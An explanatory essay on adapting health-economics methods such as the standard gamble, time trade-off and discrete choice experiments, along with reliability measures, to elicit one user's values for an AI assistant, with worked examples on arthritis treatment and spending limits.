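# Measuring an individual's values for an AI assistant with methods from health economics

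## What it means to measure one person's values

Health economists measure how much people value different states of health and express the result as a number called a utility. Governments use these numbers to decide which treatments to pay for. The numbers come from interviews and surveys in which people make trade-offs, for example between a longer life and a healthier one. People also make such trade-offs outside medicine, so the same methods might help tell an AI assistant what a particular user wants it to aim for. A user may want more free time, more income and less back pain, and an assistant that compares two job offers has to weigh these against each other. But health economists developed their methods to average the answers of many people, and there is less evidence on how well the same questions work for one person.

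### Utility and the two ends of its scale

Utilities are most useful in choices under risk. To find the expected utility of an option, one multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Suppose a patient gives full health a utility of 1, death a utility of 0, and life with severe heart disease a utility of 0.8. An operation with a 90% chance of full health and a 10% chance of death then has an expected utility of

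0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

This is more than 0.8, so by the patient's own values the operation is worth the risk. If the chance of success were 75%, it would not be.

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern justified this sum in the 1940s by proving that anyone whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if maximizing expected utility. One condition is that a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Real people break these conditions fairly often, which causes much of the difficulty in measuring utilities.

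The proof doesn't fix the zero point or the size of a unit. Multiplying all of the patient's utilities by 100 and adding 32 to each would change none of the patient's choices, just as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change how warm it is. A utility of 0.8 therefore means nothing until two outcomes, called anchors, have fixed values. One anchor would fix the zero but not the unit. In health, the usual anchors are full health at 1 and being dead at 0, and a state that someone considers worse than being dead gets a negative number. Everyday life has no equally obvious pair of anchors.

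Three methods matter most here. In the standard gamble, which comes directly from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, a person chooses between a certain state of health and a gamble that leads to either full health or death. The method finds the lowest chance of full health at which the person would take the gamble. The time trade-off, which George Torrance and colleagues developed for health care in the 1970s, finds how many years in full health a person values as much as a longer life in a worse state. In a discrete choice experiment, a person makes a series of choices between described options, and researchers use those choices to estimate the weight of each attribute. This method is based on random utility theory, which treats each choice as depending partly on the attributes and partly on factors that look random to an observer.

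The methods give different numbers for the same health state. Morimoto and Fukui (2007), in *Utilities Measured by Rating Scale, Time Trade-off, and Standard Gamble*, collected 993 utilities from 164 articles and found that the standard gamble strongly tended to give the highest values. The lowest usually came from a rating scale, on which people mark a point between death and perfect health. For moderate angina (chest pain from heart disease), one group of healthy volunteers gave values of about 0.9 with the standard gamble, 0.83 with the time trade-off and 0.72 with the rating scale. Anyone who gives an assistant a utility should therefore also record which method produced it.

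### Why health systems can work with averages

A health service multiplies the utility of a health state by the years spent in it. The result is measured in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, where one QALY equals one year in full health. Ten years in a state with a utility of 0.7 count as seven QALYs. A treatment that raises a patient from 0.6 to 0.8 for ten years adds two QALYs. If it costs £20,000, the service pays £10,000 per QALY, which it can compare with the cost per QALY of a hip replacement or a cancer drug.

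In Britain, the utilities in this sum reflect the preferences of the general public, not those of the patient who gets the treatment. Patients describe their health on a questionnaire called the EQ-5D, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression, and a formula called a value set turns the description into a utility. Under the rules quoted in *Modular update* from NICE, the body that advises the National Health Service on which treatments to fund, the values must reflect the preferences of a representative sample of the UK public. The newest value set, reported in *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, is based on interviews that used the time trade-off to value 102 health states. The study's protocol, *UK Valuation of EQ-5D-5L* by Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues, planned for 1,200 interviews. NICE confirmed in August 2026 that it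 will adopt the new value set, according to *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, a notice from the drug industry's trade body, the ABPI.

Averaging makes sense for this purpose. NICE has to recommend or reject a drug for everyone, so it has to combine people's values into one set somehow. Whether the arithmetic mean is the right way to do this is open to dispute, and *Towards a Pluralistic Conception of Value in Health* (Schneider, 2023) critically examines its near-universal use.

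An assistant, by contrast, can act differently for each user. It is closer to a doctor advising one patient, and Morimoto and Fukui thought the ideal in that case might be to ask the patient. People's preferences also differ enough to matter. *The Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions (OPUF) tool* describes a British online survey that takes about seven minutes and produces a value set for a single respondent. The pilot produced one for each of its 50 participants, and their preferences varied considerably. Schneider (2024) repeated the exercise with 874 people in *Exploring health preference heterogeneity in the UK*. Personal value sets are therefore feasible to produce, but how far to trust each one remains an open question.

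### How assistants learn what people want

The assistants now in wide use are large language models, and developers usually train them on pooled judgments. Annotators see two answers to the same request and mark the better one. The developers then fit a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score so that higher-scoring answers are the ones annotators tend to pick. Finally they adjust the assistant so that it produces answers with high scores. The usual formula linking scores to choices also appears in many discrete choice experiments:

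probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Some developers replace part of the human judgment with an AI model that compares answers against a written list of principles. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a way to limit human input to writing the principles. The assistant still has one standard for all its users.

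*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) illustrates a drawback of pooling with annotators who split 60 to 40 between direct answers and answers with careful caveats. In the formula above, that split gives the direct answer a lead of about 0.41. The lead would be the same if every annotator were torn and leaned slightly towards directness, so the score doesn't distinguish mild agreement from firm disagreement. If developers train an assistant hard for high scores, it will give direct answers nearly always rather than 60% of the time, and the 40% who prefer caveats will rarely get them. Someone in the minority on length, formality and detail gets an assistant that suits them badly on all three.

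Personalized alignment means fitting an assistant's behaviour to one user's values. Gârbacea reports that personalized models beat ordinary ones by 15 to 30% on a benchmark called LaMP. But the benchmark's tasks include predicting a user's product rating and writing a headline in the user's style, and success at those is weak evidence that a model can predict how much income the user would give up for a shorter commute. Gârbacea also acknowledges that personalization can trap people in their existing views or make them easier to manipulate, and proposes safety limits that apply to every user.

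A model of a person's values can be fitted to stated preferences, which people report, or to revealed preferences, which an observer infers from behaviour. Ziems and colleagues borrow this distinction from economics and give the example of a student who keeps asking for direct answers. An assistant that learns from the requests will give direct answers, while one that serves the student's aim of learning the subject might offer hints. The health methods all use stated preferences. They measure how much of one thing a person says they would give up for another, so they could add an exchange rate between outcomes to a record of clicks and ratings.

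### Reliability and validity

Any such exchange rate contains error. Researchers check for it by asking the same people the same questions again, and the agreement between the two sets of answers is the test-retest reliability. For numerical answers they usually report the intraclass correlation, or ICC:

ICC = true variance / (true variance + error variance)

Variance measures spread. True variance comes from real differences between people, and error variance comes from noise. An ICC of 1 means there is no noise. *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) calls ICC values below 0.5 poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good and above 0.9 excellent. It advises applying these bands to the whole confidence interval, not only to the central estimate.

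For answers that fall into categories, such as a choice between two options, the usual statistic is kappa, which removes the agreement that would arise by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If a person answers 100 two-way questions twice and gives the same answer to 80 of them, the raw agreement is 80%. If they pick each side half the time on both occasions, chance alone would produce 50% agreement, and kappa is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60. If they instead pick the safer option 80% of the time on both occasions, chance agreement rises to 68% and kappa drops to 0.38. Kappa is commonly labelled moderate from 0.41 to 0.60 and substantial from 0.61 to 0.80. *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a study of agreement between clinicians, uses these labels but acknowledges that they are arbitrary. McHugh, writing about health-care data,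 considers them too generous and would treat any kappa below 0.60 as inadequate.

Kappa can thus describe one person's consistency, but the ICC defined above needs a sample of several people, and its value depends on who they are. *We need to talk about reliability* (Matheson, 2019) gives the example of a bathroom scale that can always tell a brick from a feather but is useless for sorting bricks by weight. Similarly, a questionnaire can have a higher ICC in a group whose members differ greatly, without measuring any of them more accurately.

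The invented figures below show what this means for utilities. Six people value the same health state, and each answer contains some error.

| Person | True utility | Measured utility | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.99 | +0.09 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.67 | +0.12 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.63 | −0.12 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| E | 0.80 | 0.68 | −0.12 |
| F | 0.60 | 0.71 | +0.11 |
| Mean | 0.667 | 0.663 | −0.003 |

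The mean is almost exactly right because the errors above and below the truth cancel, but each score is off by about 0.1. C values the state more highly than F does, yet C's measured score is lower. The reliability of these scores is 0.70.

Matheson gives the arithmetic for the general case. The typical error in one score, called the standard error of measurement, is the standard deviation of the scores times √(1 − ICC). Here that is 0.22 × √0.30, or about 0.12. In a group mean, the error shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so with 1,200 respondents it would be 0.12 / √1,200, or about 0.0035. Each respondent's own score would be as uncertain as before. If one of the six answered again a month later, the new score would have to differ by about 0.33 to rule out chance at the usual 95% level. For an assistant, the typical error matters more than the ICC, because if two plans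 differ by 0.05 in utility for this user, a score with an error of 0.12 is too imprecise to show which is better.

The standards therefore differ by use. Matheson cites a long-standing recommendation that reliability be at least 0.7 for basic research and at least 0.9, preferably 0.95, where important decisions depend on the score. Even at 0.9, the typical error is almost a third of the standard deviation. Standards for repeated questionnaires have traditionally been less strict, partly because a person may have changed between the two dates, so a low ICC does not prove that the questions are bad.

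Two methods can make a single person's score more accurate. The first is to repeat the questions and average the scores. Averaging four rounds would halve the error if the errors were independent, but they may well not be, since people remember their earlier answers. The second is to move each score towards the group mean in proportion to its unreliability. With a reliability of 0.70, A's score moves from 0.99 to 0.89 and D's from 0.30 to 0.41, both close to the truth, but C's barely moves and stays wrong. Pooled data can therefore give an assistant a sensible first guess about a new user, as long as the user's own answers can override it.

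Neither remedy corrects an error that is in the same direction every time. If the wording of a question raises everybody's answer by 0.1, the mean is also 0.1 too high, and repetition only makes the wrong number more precise. A measurement also needs validity, which means that it measures what it is meant to measure. The angina figures show that a method can be reliable without being valid. Each method could give perfectly repeatable answers, but at most one of 0.9, 0.83 and 0.72 could be the volunteers' utility. Validity is harder to establish than reliability because nobody can look up a person's true utility, so researchers test whether the number predicts what the person later chooses.

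## Choosing the outcomes and the two ends of the scale

The first step in measuring a user's values is to decide which outcomes to ask about and which two will mark the ends of the scale. Health researchers have settled much of this for their field, but it is still open for a general assistant, as two invented examples illustrate.

In the first, a person with severe arthritis asks an assistant whether to stay as they are or take a treatment with an 85% chance of full relief and a 15% chance of death. If arthritis is the person's only health problem, full relief means full health, and the treatment has an expected utility of

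0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0 = 0.85

The treatment is the better choice only if the person gives life with severe arthritis a utility below 0.85.

In the second example, an assistant shops, books travel and renews subscriptions for a user, who has to decide how much it may spend without asking. A higher limit means fewer questions but more money spent on things the user would have refused. Nobody's life is at stake, and nothing corresponds to full health.

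### Results or decisions

In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked people about the long-run results of organ allocation and had a computer find a rule that produces those results. Earlier studies had asked people which of two patients should come first. Zilberstein and colleagues argue that this confuses means with ends, because it makes people reason about the allocation rule when they care about what the rule achieves. The same argument applies to asking a user about the assistant's own decisions, for example whether it should buy a £40 train ticket without checking first.

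Answers about results stay useful when the options change. Suppose the arthritis patient turns the treatment down, and doctors then cut the risk of death to 5%. We can't tell from the refusal alone whether the patient would accept the new treatment. If we know that the patient gives life with arthritis a utility of 0.90, we can predict that they would, because the new treatment's utility is 0.95, while the old one's was 0.85. Questions about results also draw on what people know best. The patient knows what the pain is like, and medical data supply the odds. A user who has to approve a spending limit directly must guess how many questions and mistakes it will cause, although the assistant could count these from its own records.

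People may also care how a result comes about. A user may want to choose a friend's birthday present personally, and value the same present less if the assistant picked it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes a related point about promises. Many AI systems learn a reward function, which scores each moment separately and adds up the scores. Such a function can't distinguish paying a friend £50 from paying a friend £50 as promised, unless the description of the moment includes the promise. The usual remedy is to include the history in the outcome, so that "a present the user chose" and "a present the assistant chose" are different outcomes. This works for a few concerns that the user can name in advance, but every added concern multiplies the number of outcomes to value.

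### Attributes and the additive model

Researchers keep that number manageable by describing outcomes in terms of attributes, each with a few levels. The spending example has two: how many questions the user gets per week, and how much money per month goes on things the user would have refused. The additive model assumes that each level has a score, that each attribute has a weight, and that the utility of an outcome is the weighted sum:

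utility = w₁ × s₁ + w₂ × s₂ + …

The scores run from 0 for an attribute's worst level to 1 for its best, and the weights add up to 1. Six attributes with four levels each can combine into 4,096 outcomes, but the model describes them all with 18 numbers: 12 scores for the levels between worst and best, and 6 weights. Zilberstein and colleagues show that without some such structure, the number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of attributes, even if more of each attribute is always better.

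Suppose the user scores 20 questions a week at 0, 5 questions at 0.7 and 1 question at 1. For unwanted spending, £100 a month scores 0, £20 scores 0.8 and £0 scores 1. The weights are 0.4 for questions and 0.6 for unwanted spending.

| Spending limit | Questions per week | Unwanted spending per month | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10 | 20 | £0 | 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.60 |
| £50 | 5 | £20 | 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.76 |
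| £200 | 1 | £100 | 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.40 |

The £50 limit has the highest utility for any weight on questions between about 0.22 and 0.73, so a rough estimate of the user's values is good enough. If the assistant later gets better at guessing what the user wants, and a £200 limit leads to only £30 a month of unwanted spending, the utility of the £200 limit rises to 0.82. The user could then switch to it without answering any new questions.

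The sum is only right if the value of one attribute doesn't depend on the level of another. Suppose the assistant can also send a weekly list of its purchases. The list is worth a lot to a user whose assistant spends freely and almost nothing to one who has already approved every purchase, so no single weight fits both cases. Health and length of life also interact. An improvement in health is worth more the longer it lasts, so the QALY calculation multiplies quality by time instead of adding them.

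A simple check for an interaction between two attributes is to ask the user to value the same improvement in one attribute twice, once with the other at its best level and once with it at its worst. If the answers differ, the designer of the questions can merge the two attributes into one, or add a term for the pair, such as w₁₂ × s₁ × s₂. But six attributes form 15 pairs, and each extra term takes more answers to estimate. A survey can divide the extra questions among a thousand people. A single user will probably tire before answering them all, so a model of one person may have to leave out interactions that exist.

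### Anchors outside health

If the spending example used the anchors from health economics, full health and death, the question would be what risk of death the user would accept to avoid 15 questions a week. Most people would accept practically none, so every spending limit would have a utility very close to 1, and ordinary measurement error would hide the differences between limits.

The table uses local anchors instead, with the worst levels of both attributes at 0 and the best levels of both at 1. This spreads the answers out, but it also makes every number, including the weights, depend on those two ends. The user's 0.76 for a £50 limit can't be compared with a patient's 0.76 for arthritis. If the worst case for unwanted spending were £500 a month, and each pound still mattered as much as before, the same preferences would raise the weight on money from 0.6 to about 0.88 and lower the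 other weight from 0.4 to about 0.12. So a user who says that money is 60% of what matters hasn't told the assistant much unless both of them know what range of spending that covers.

To compare scores from two scales, the assistant has to place the ends of one scale on the other:

utility on the wide scale = a + (b − a) × utility on the local scale

Here a and b are the positions of the local worst and best outcomes on the wide scale. If a year with the worst spending arrangement has a utility of 0.60 and a year with the best has 0.62, a year with the £50 limit has a utility of about 0.615. The assistant would need this step to weigh spending against, say, free time. But the user also has to supply a and b, and the wide scale needs its own anchors. "The best year I can realistically imagine" might serve as the top, although it will mean different things to different users, and perhaps to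 the same user at different times.

Another possibility is to measure everything in money. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (2026), Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues showed about 3,000 Americans pairs of life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The stories were a few paragraphs long and came from 28 templates that covered family, work, hobbies and cause of death. The researchers randomly varied details such as income and age at death, which let them express the value of the rest of a story in terms of income. For example, a story with a value of 0.5 improves on the average story by as much as a rise in income of about 65% would. This approach doesn't require a best or worst possible life, and nobody has to think about probabilities. But with only 28 templates, the researchers couldn't tell which parts of a story people liked.

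The results are also more reliable for the group than for any one person. Two people who saw the same pair of stories agreed 61% of the time, and the same person repeated a choice 74% of the time after four weeks. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model instructed to answer as an American adult, matched a given respondent about two-thirds of the time. This was more often than another person did, partly because the model's answers were less noisy. Giving it the respondent's age, gender and family situation, and even answers to eight questions about attitudes to work, risk and money, made no meaningful difference. Abdel Haq and colleagues say they can't establish whether a model can recover a particular individual's preferences. So such a model, like other pooled data, gives an assistant only a first guess about a new user. Values measured in money also change with the user's finances, since an extra £1,000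 usually matters less after a large pay rise.

### Outcomes people refuse to trade

All of this assumes that enough of one thing can make up for the loss of another, which some people reject for certain outcomes. The arthritis patient may refuse any risk of death, perhaps for religious reasons or because they have young children. A standard gamble would then put the utility of severe arthritis at 1, the same as full health, even though the patient plainly feels it is worse. A user may likewise insist that the assistant never borrow money in their name, however good the deal.

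An assistant can treat such a refusal as a constraint, discarding the options that violate it and comparing the rest by utility. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention this approach, and also a stricter one in which some values count infinitely more than others. Giving infinite priority to staying alive would rule out driving to the cinema, and few people live like that. It therefore makes sense to ask whether the person would still refuse if the risk were one in a million. If not, the person does make trade-offs but gives the value a very large weight, which the assistant can try to estimate.

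Sometimes a person can't say which of two outcomes is better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who can stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. If the two options were exactly equal, adding £100 to one would make it the preferred option. For many people it wouldn't, because the options are good and bad in such different ways. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a preferential gap. A single utility for each option can't represent it, since two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Such gaps may be common. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) summarizes experiments by Cettolin and Riedl in which about half of the participants chose in ways that standard models of rational preference don't allow.

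One way to represent a gap is to store a range. If the patient's utility for severe arthritis ran from 0.75 to 0.90, the treatment's 0.85 would fall within that range. The assistant should then explain the reasons for each option and leave the decision to the patient.

### Preferences and values

A complete set of trade-offs could still leave out why the user makes them. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that most don't define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that an assistant without the reasons can't tell how a preference extends to a new case. Someone who turns down a job with a long drive may want more time at home or just hate driving. Those reasons lead to different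 answers about a job with an equally long train ride.

They conclude that learning a reward function from preferences suits only narrow tasks in which people are willing to put their values on one scale, and that a general assistant should follow the standards of a good assistant. This is a fair objection to running someone's whole life from one formula, but a good assistant advising the arthritis patient would still need some measure of how bad the arthritis is for that patient.

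*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models learn the value behind a user's choices or a surface feature that happens to go with it. In the paper's example, a user keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain things, all of whom happen to be family doctors. In the test, a model read up to 40 choices in which a user always preferred, for instance, an option that avoided harm and used formal language to one that served justice and used informal language. The next choice paired avoiding harm with informal language and justice with formal language, and the model had to predict which option the user would pick. Across nine models, the predictions followed the value only 30% of the time, when chance would be 50%. Extra examples made no difference. Telling the models to go by the underlying value raised the figure to 33%, and letting them reason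 step by step lowered it to 25%.

These numbers are weaker evidence against the models than they appear. The examples fitted both explanations perfectly, so neither prediction was wrong unless the instructions specified which explanation to use. There is also no human score on the same task. People predicted the value-based choice 91% of the time in a related check, but the researchers had told them the user's value beforehand, and models also did well when they had that information. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

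An assistant that only watches what its user does is still left with ambiguous evidence. It can resolve the ambiguity by asking a question, such as whether the user would rather see a specialist who explains things or a family doctor who rushes. Discrete choice experiments consist of such questions, with the attributes varied independently of each other.

An assistant can also ask for the reasons directly. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) defines values as criteria that people use in choosing and that matter to them for more than practical reasons. When someone picks a restaurant for dinner with an old friend, wanting it to be open that night is practical, while wanting an atmosphere that lets the two feel close reflects a value. In the paper's method, Moral Graph Elicitation, a chatbot interviews people about what they pay attention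 to when making a certain kind of choice. If they answer with slogans, it asks for a story from their own life or about someone they admire. It then writes a short "values card", which the person can edit.

The researchers tried this with 500 Americans, who said how an assistant should respond to one of three contentious requests, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. Of these participants, 97% arrived at a card. They then read stories in which a fictional person moved from one value to another, and judged whether that person had become wiser. The majority judgments linked 85 values into a graph, and 89% of participants felt that the process represented them well. That is encouraging, but showing that the cards predict later choices would be stronger evidence. GPT-4 also wrote the stories, which may have swayed people's judgments.

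The graph ranks values by what a group thinks, so it is of little use to an assistant with one user. The interview is more useful because it can reveal attributes that nobody thought to list. A user who wants to approve every purchase may explain that they were once in debt and need to feel in control of their money, which neither attribute in the spending table captures. But a values card has no weights, so the assistant would still have to ask how many extra questions a week the user would accept in exchange for that feeling of control.

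## Asking with the standard gamble and the time trade-off

The arthritis patient's decision depends on whether life with severe arthritis is worth more or less than the treatment's 0.85. The standard gamble and the time trade-off both estimate how much the patient values that life by offering a series of choices and changing one quantity until the patient can't say which option is better.

### The standard gamble

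Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, give a typical wording. The interviewer describes the condition, then asks the patient to imagine a new drug that needs only one dose. It cures the condition with some probability and otherwise causes a painless death. Would the patient take the pill? With the arthritis patient, the interview might go like this:

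| Chance of cure | Chance of death | Patient's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | Take the pill |
| 50% | 50% | Refuse |
| 95% | 5% | Take the pill |
| 80% | 20% | Refuse |
| 90% | 10% | Can't decide |

The patient is indifferent when the chance of a cure, p, is 0.90. At that point the two options have the same expected utility, so

utility of arthritis = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p = 0.90

Some people would take the pill even with no chance of a cure, because they consider the state worse than being dead. The interviewer then makes death the sure option, and the gamble becomes a chance p of full health against a chance 1 − p of living in the state. Death has a utility of 0, so at indifference

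0 = p × 1 + (1 − p) × u, which gives u = −p / (1 − p)

Someone who would need a 20% chance of full health to accept this gamble gives the state a utility of −0.25. At 50% the utility is −1, and at 95% it is −19. One answer of −19 can greatly lower a group's average, so researchers often limit the scale. *Use of Bayesian methods to model the SF-6D health state preference based data* describes a study that recorded −p instead, which turns −19 into −0.95. An assistant with one user doesn't average across people, so it could keep the original formula. But it should treat very low values with caution, since a change in p from 0.95 to 0.90 moves the utility from −19 to −9.

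Death is also an absurd stake for a problem that lasts a day. Robinson, Breckons and colleagues (2025), in *A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures*, dealt with this by chaining two gambles. They asked 302 members of the British public to value a severe but longer-lasting health state in the usual way, against full health and death. Respondents then chose between a day with an epileptic seizure and a gamble whose outcomes were a day in perfect health and a day in the severe state. The utility of the seizure is

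u = p + (1 − p) × utility of the severe state

If a respondent values the severe state at 0.3 and is indifferent at p = 0.4, the seizure's value is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.58. With chaining, an error in the value of the severe state carries over into every value that depends on it.

All of these formulas assume that people judge a gamble by its expected utility. Under that assumption, going from a 0% to a 1% risk of death matters exactly as much as going from 40% to 41%, which few people feel is true. The main argument for the standard gamble is that it reflects a person's attitude to risk. *Measuring Aversion to Health Risks* quotes the view of Torrance and colleagues that it is the only method that does this and is therefore the right one for decisions under uncertainty, such as the arthritis patient's.

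### The time trade-off

In the time trade-off, the patient compares two lives of known length. Janssen, Oppe and colleagues (2013), in *Introducing the composite time trade-off*, print the script that their interviewers used. Life A is ten years in full health, followed by death. Life B is ten years with the health problems, also followed by death. Nearly everyone prefers Life A, so the interviewer shortens it until the two lives seem equally good. If x years in full health are worth the same as t years in the state, then

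x × 1 = t × u, which gives u = x / t

The arthritis patient settles on 8 years in full health for 10 years with arthritis, so the utility is 0.80.

Life A can't be shorter than zero years, so this version can't produce a negative number. The composite time trade-off adds a second stage for people who give up all ten years. Life B now starts with ten years in full health and continues with ten years in the bad state, while Life A is again up to ten years in full health. At indifference

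x = 10 + 10 × u, which gives u = (x − 10) / 10

A person who would accept 7 years in full health instead of Life B gives the state a utility of −0.3. The lowest possible utility is −1, given by someone who would rather die at once than live through Life B. This limit depends on the number of years the researchers added. An older procedure allowed much lower values. Respondents said how many years of full health, out of a total of ten, would make up for spending the rest in the bad state. Someone who needed nine years and nine months to make up for three months would give the state a utility of −9.75 / 0.25, or −39. Attema, Edelaar-Peeters and colleagues (2013), in *Time trade-off*, report that this was the lowest value respondents could reach in most of the early studies of the EQ-5D.

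The time trade-off avoids probabilities, so a person who misjudges small risks can still give a sensible answer. But it assumes that every year in a state has the same value, which economists call constant proportional trade-off. Someone who accepts 8 good years in place of 10 in the state should accept 32 in place of 40. The second stage of the composite version also assumes that ten good years beforehand don't change how bad the later years are.

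Many people care less about distant years than about the next few, and the years they give up in this task are the last ones. Attema and colleagues note that ignoring this preference makes utilities too low. Suppose each year counts 5% less to the arthritis patient than the year before. Eight years in full health are then worth about 84% of ten, so the utility rises from 0.80 to 0.84.

### One patient, two answers

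The standard gamble gives severe arthritis a utility of 0.90, which is above the treatment's 0.85, so the patient should stay as they are. The time trade-off gives 0.80, so the patient should have the treatment. Allowing for the lower value of later years raises the time trade-off figure to 0.84, which still narrowly favors treatment.

The standard gamble is closer to the decision at hand. The patient said they would refuse a pill with a 20% risk of death and hesitate at 10%, so it would be odd to recommend a treatment with a 15% risk because of their time trade-off answer. But part of the 0.90 may reflect dread of the gamble rather than contentment with arthritis.

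Bursztajn and Hamm (1982), in *The Clinical Utility of Utility Assessment*, warned doctors about this kind of inconsistency. They thought utility methods could support a conversation with a patient but not replace it, and that getting different answers was "by no means a tragic flaw" if people used the methods critically. An assistant could use them this way by showing the patient both results and asking why they differ. If the patient says, "I'd give up two years, but I couldn't go into an operation knowing I might not wake up," the assistant learns more about the reason for the gap than it could from either number.

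### Searching for the indifference point

The interview in the table jumped between high and low probabilities, a procedure known as ping-pong. Titration moves in one direction in small steps, for example from a 100% chance of a cure to 95%, 90% and so on. Bisection halves the remaining range with each question. An interviewer using it would ask the arthritis patient about 50%, then 75%, then 87.5%, and after six questions would have narrowed the answer to a range of less than two percentage points.

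A perfectly consistent person would give the same number whichever search procedure was used. Lenert, Cher and colleagues (1998), in *The Effect of Search Procedures on Utility Elicitations*, tested this with two computer programs that differed only in the search procedure. They randomly assigned healthy volunteers to titration or ping-pong and asked them to value two conditions caused by Gaucher's disease, an inherited disorder. Average utilities were 0.10 to 0.15 higher with titration, for both the standard gamble and the time trade-off. When both the search procedure and the valuation method differed, the gap for a single health state reached 0.28.

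A shift of that size could reverse the arthritis patient's decision. If the 0.90 had come from titration, ping-pong might have produced 0.75 or 0.80, and the standard gamble would also have favored treatment. The gap did not shrink when the volunteers repeated the task two and three weeks into the study. Lenert and colleagues concluded that the process of asking heavily influences utilities and may even create them.

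One possible reason is that titration lets people finish early. If the questions start from a certain cure and the risk rises slowly, an early refusal ends the series and gives a high utility. Attema and colleagues mention that respondents may notice this and answer strategically. They also cite a study in which higher starting points produced higher values. But ping-pong isn't clearly better, because people find it harder to follow. *A pilot Internet "Value of Health" Panel* used titration for that reason.

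Robinson and colleagues showed every gamble in one list instead of one after another, from a 100% to a 0% chance of death in steps of ten points. This is quick, and the software can block contradictory answers, but respondents may be drawn to the middle of the list. The steps are also too coarse for the arthritis patient, because they can place the utility between 0.8 and 0.9 but can't show whether it is above 0.85.

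Smaller steps help only up to a point because, as Chajewska and colleagues observe, people make the most errors close to their indifference point, which is where the last few questions of any search fall. Researchers can average out such errors when they test a language model. *Measuring risk preferences in large language models using adaptive binary search* describes a search for the payoff at which a model switches from a safer option to a riskier one, with 50 queries at every step. A human user would not put up with that many questions, but an assistant can use the same search procedure each time, so that the user's answers are comparable, and store the range between the last clear "yes" and the last clear "no" instead of the midpoint.

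### The time horizon

Both methods also require a stated duration for the health state. Most studies use ten years, mainly so that their results are comparable. A healthy 30-year-old may find this odd to imagine, since both of the lives being compared end by age 40.

Matza, Boye and colleagues (2015), in *The time horizon matters*, compared ten years with a horizon based on each person's own life expectancy, rounded to 20, 30, 40 or 50 years. They interviewed members of the public in London about mild, moderate and severe arthritis of the hip. These are the average utilities from their larger sample, 101 people who answered with both horizons:

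| Arthritis | Time trade-off, 10 years | Time trade-off, life expectancy | Standard gamble, 10 years | Standard gamble, life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Moderate | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Severe | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.36 |

The longer horizon lowered every average, although only three of the six differences were statistically significant. Attema and Brouwer (2010), in *On the (not so) constant proportional trade-off in TTO*, instead found higher values for longer durations, and the review by Attema and colleagues found no consistent pattern. Correcting every user's answer by the same amount would therefore be a mistake. In an online comparison, Versteegh, Attema and colleagues (2013), in *Time to tweak the TTO*, found that duration also systematically changed the relative importance of different parts of health, so weights that fit a month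 of poor health may be wrong for a decade of it.

In a study by Matza and colleagues, all 101 people rated mild arthritis above moderate arthritis on a scale from 0 to 100. But 65% of them gave the two states the same utility in the ten-year standard gamble, and 49% did in the ten-year time trade-off. With the longer horizon, the shares fell to 54% and 38%. The drop was not statistically significant in this group, though it was in an earlier, smaller one. The tasks moved in steps of a tenth, which probably accounts for some of the ties. Averages don't show these ties because they combine the people who gave them with the people who did distinguish the two states. An assistant that relied on one user's gamble could easily conclude that the user doesn't care whether their arthritis gets worse.

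An assistant can fix this problem by asking about the period that the decision covers. If the treatment would affect the patient for about 25 years, the question should say 25 years.

### Interviewers and screens

Health economists prefer trained interviewers for the time trade-off, and Janssen and colleagues' figures show why. Their 121 respondents, each with an interviewer, took a median of seven steps and 68 seconds to value a health state, compared with four steps and 17 seconds in an earlier internet study. Many people in the internet study gave even mild states a utility of 0, equivalent to being dead. Only 60% of the internet respondents thought the instructions were clear, while 98% of those with an interviewer did. The internet study also used a more confusing version of the task, so the difference isn't all due to the interviewers. Even with an interviewer, 60% of people found it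 difficult to say exactly where the two lives became equal.

Online gambles have worked better. In the study by Robinson and colleagues, 65% of respondents said they fully understood the task and another 32% said they partly understood it, although more than half found it at least a little difficult.

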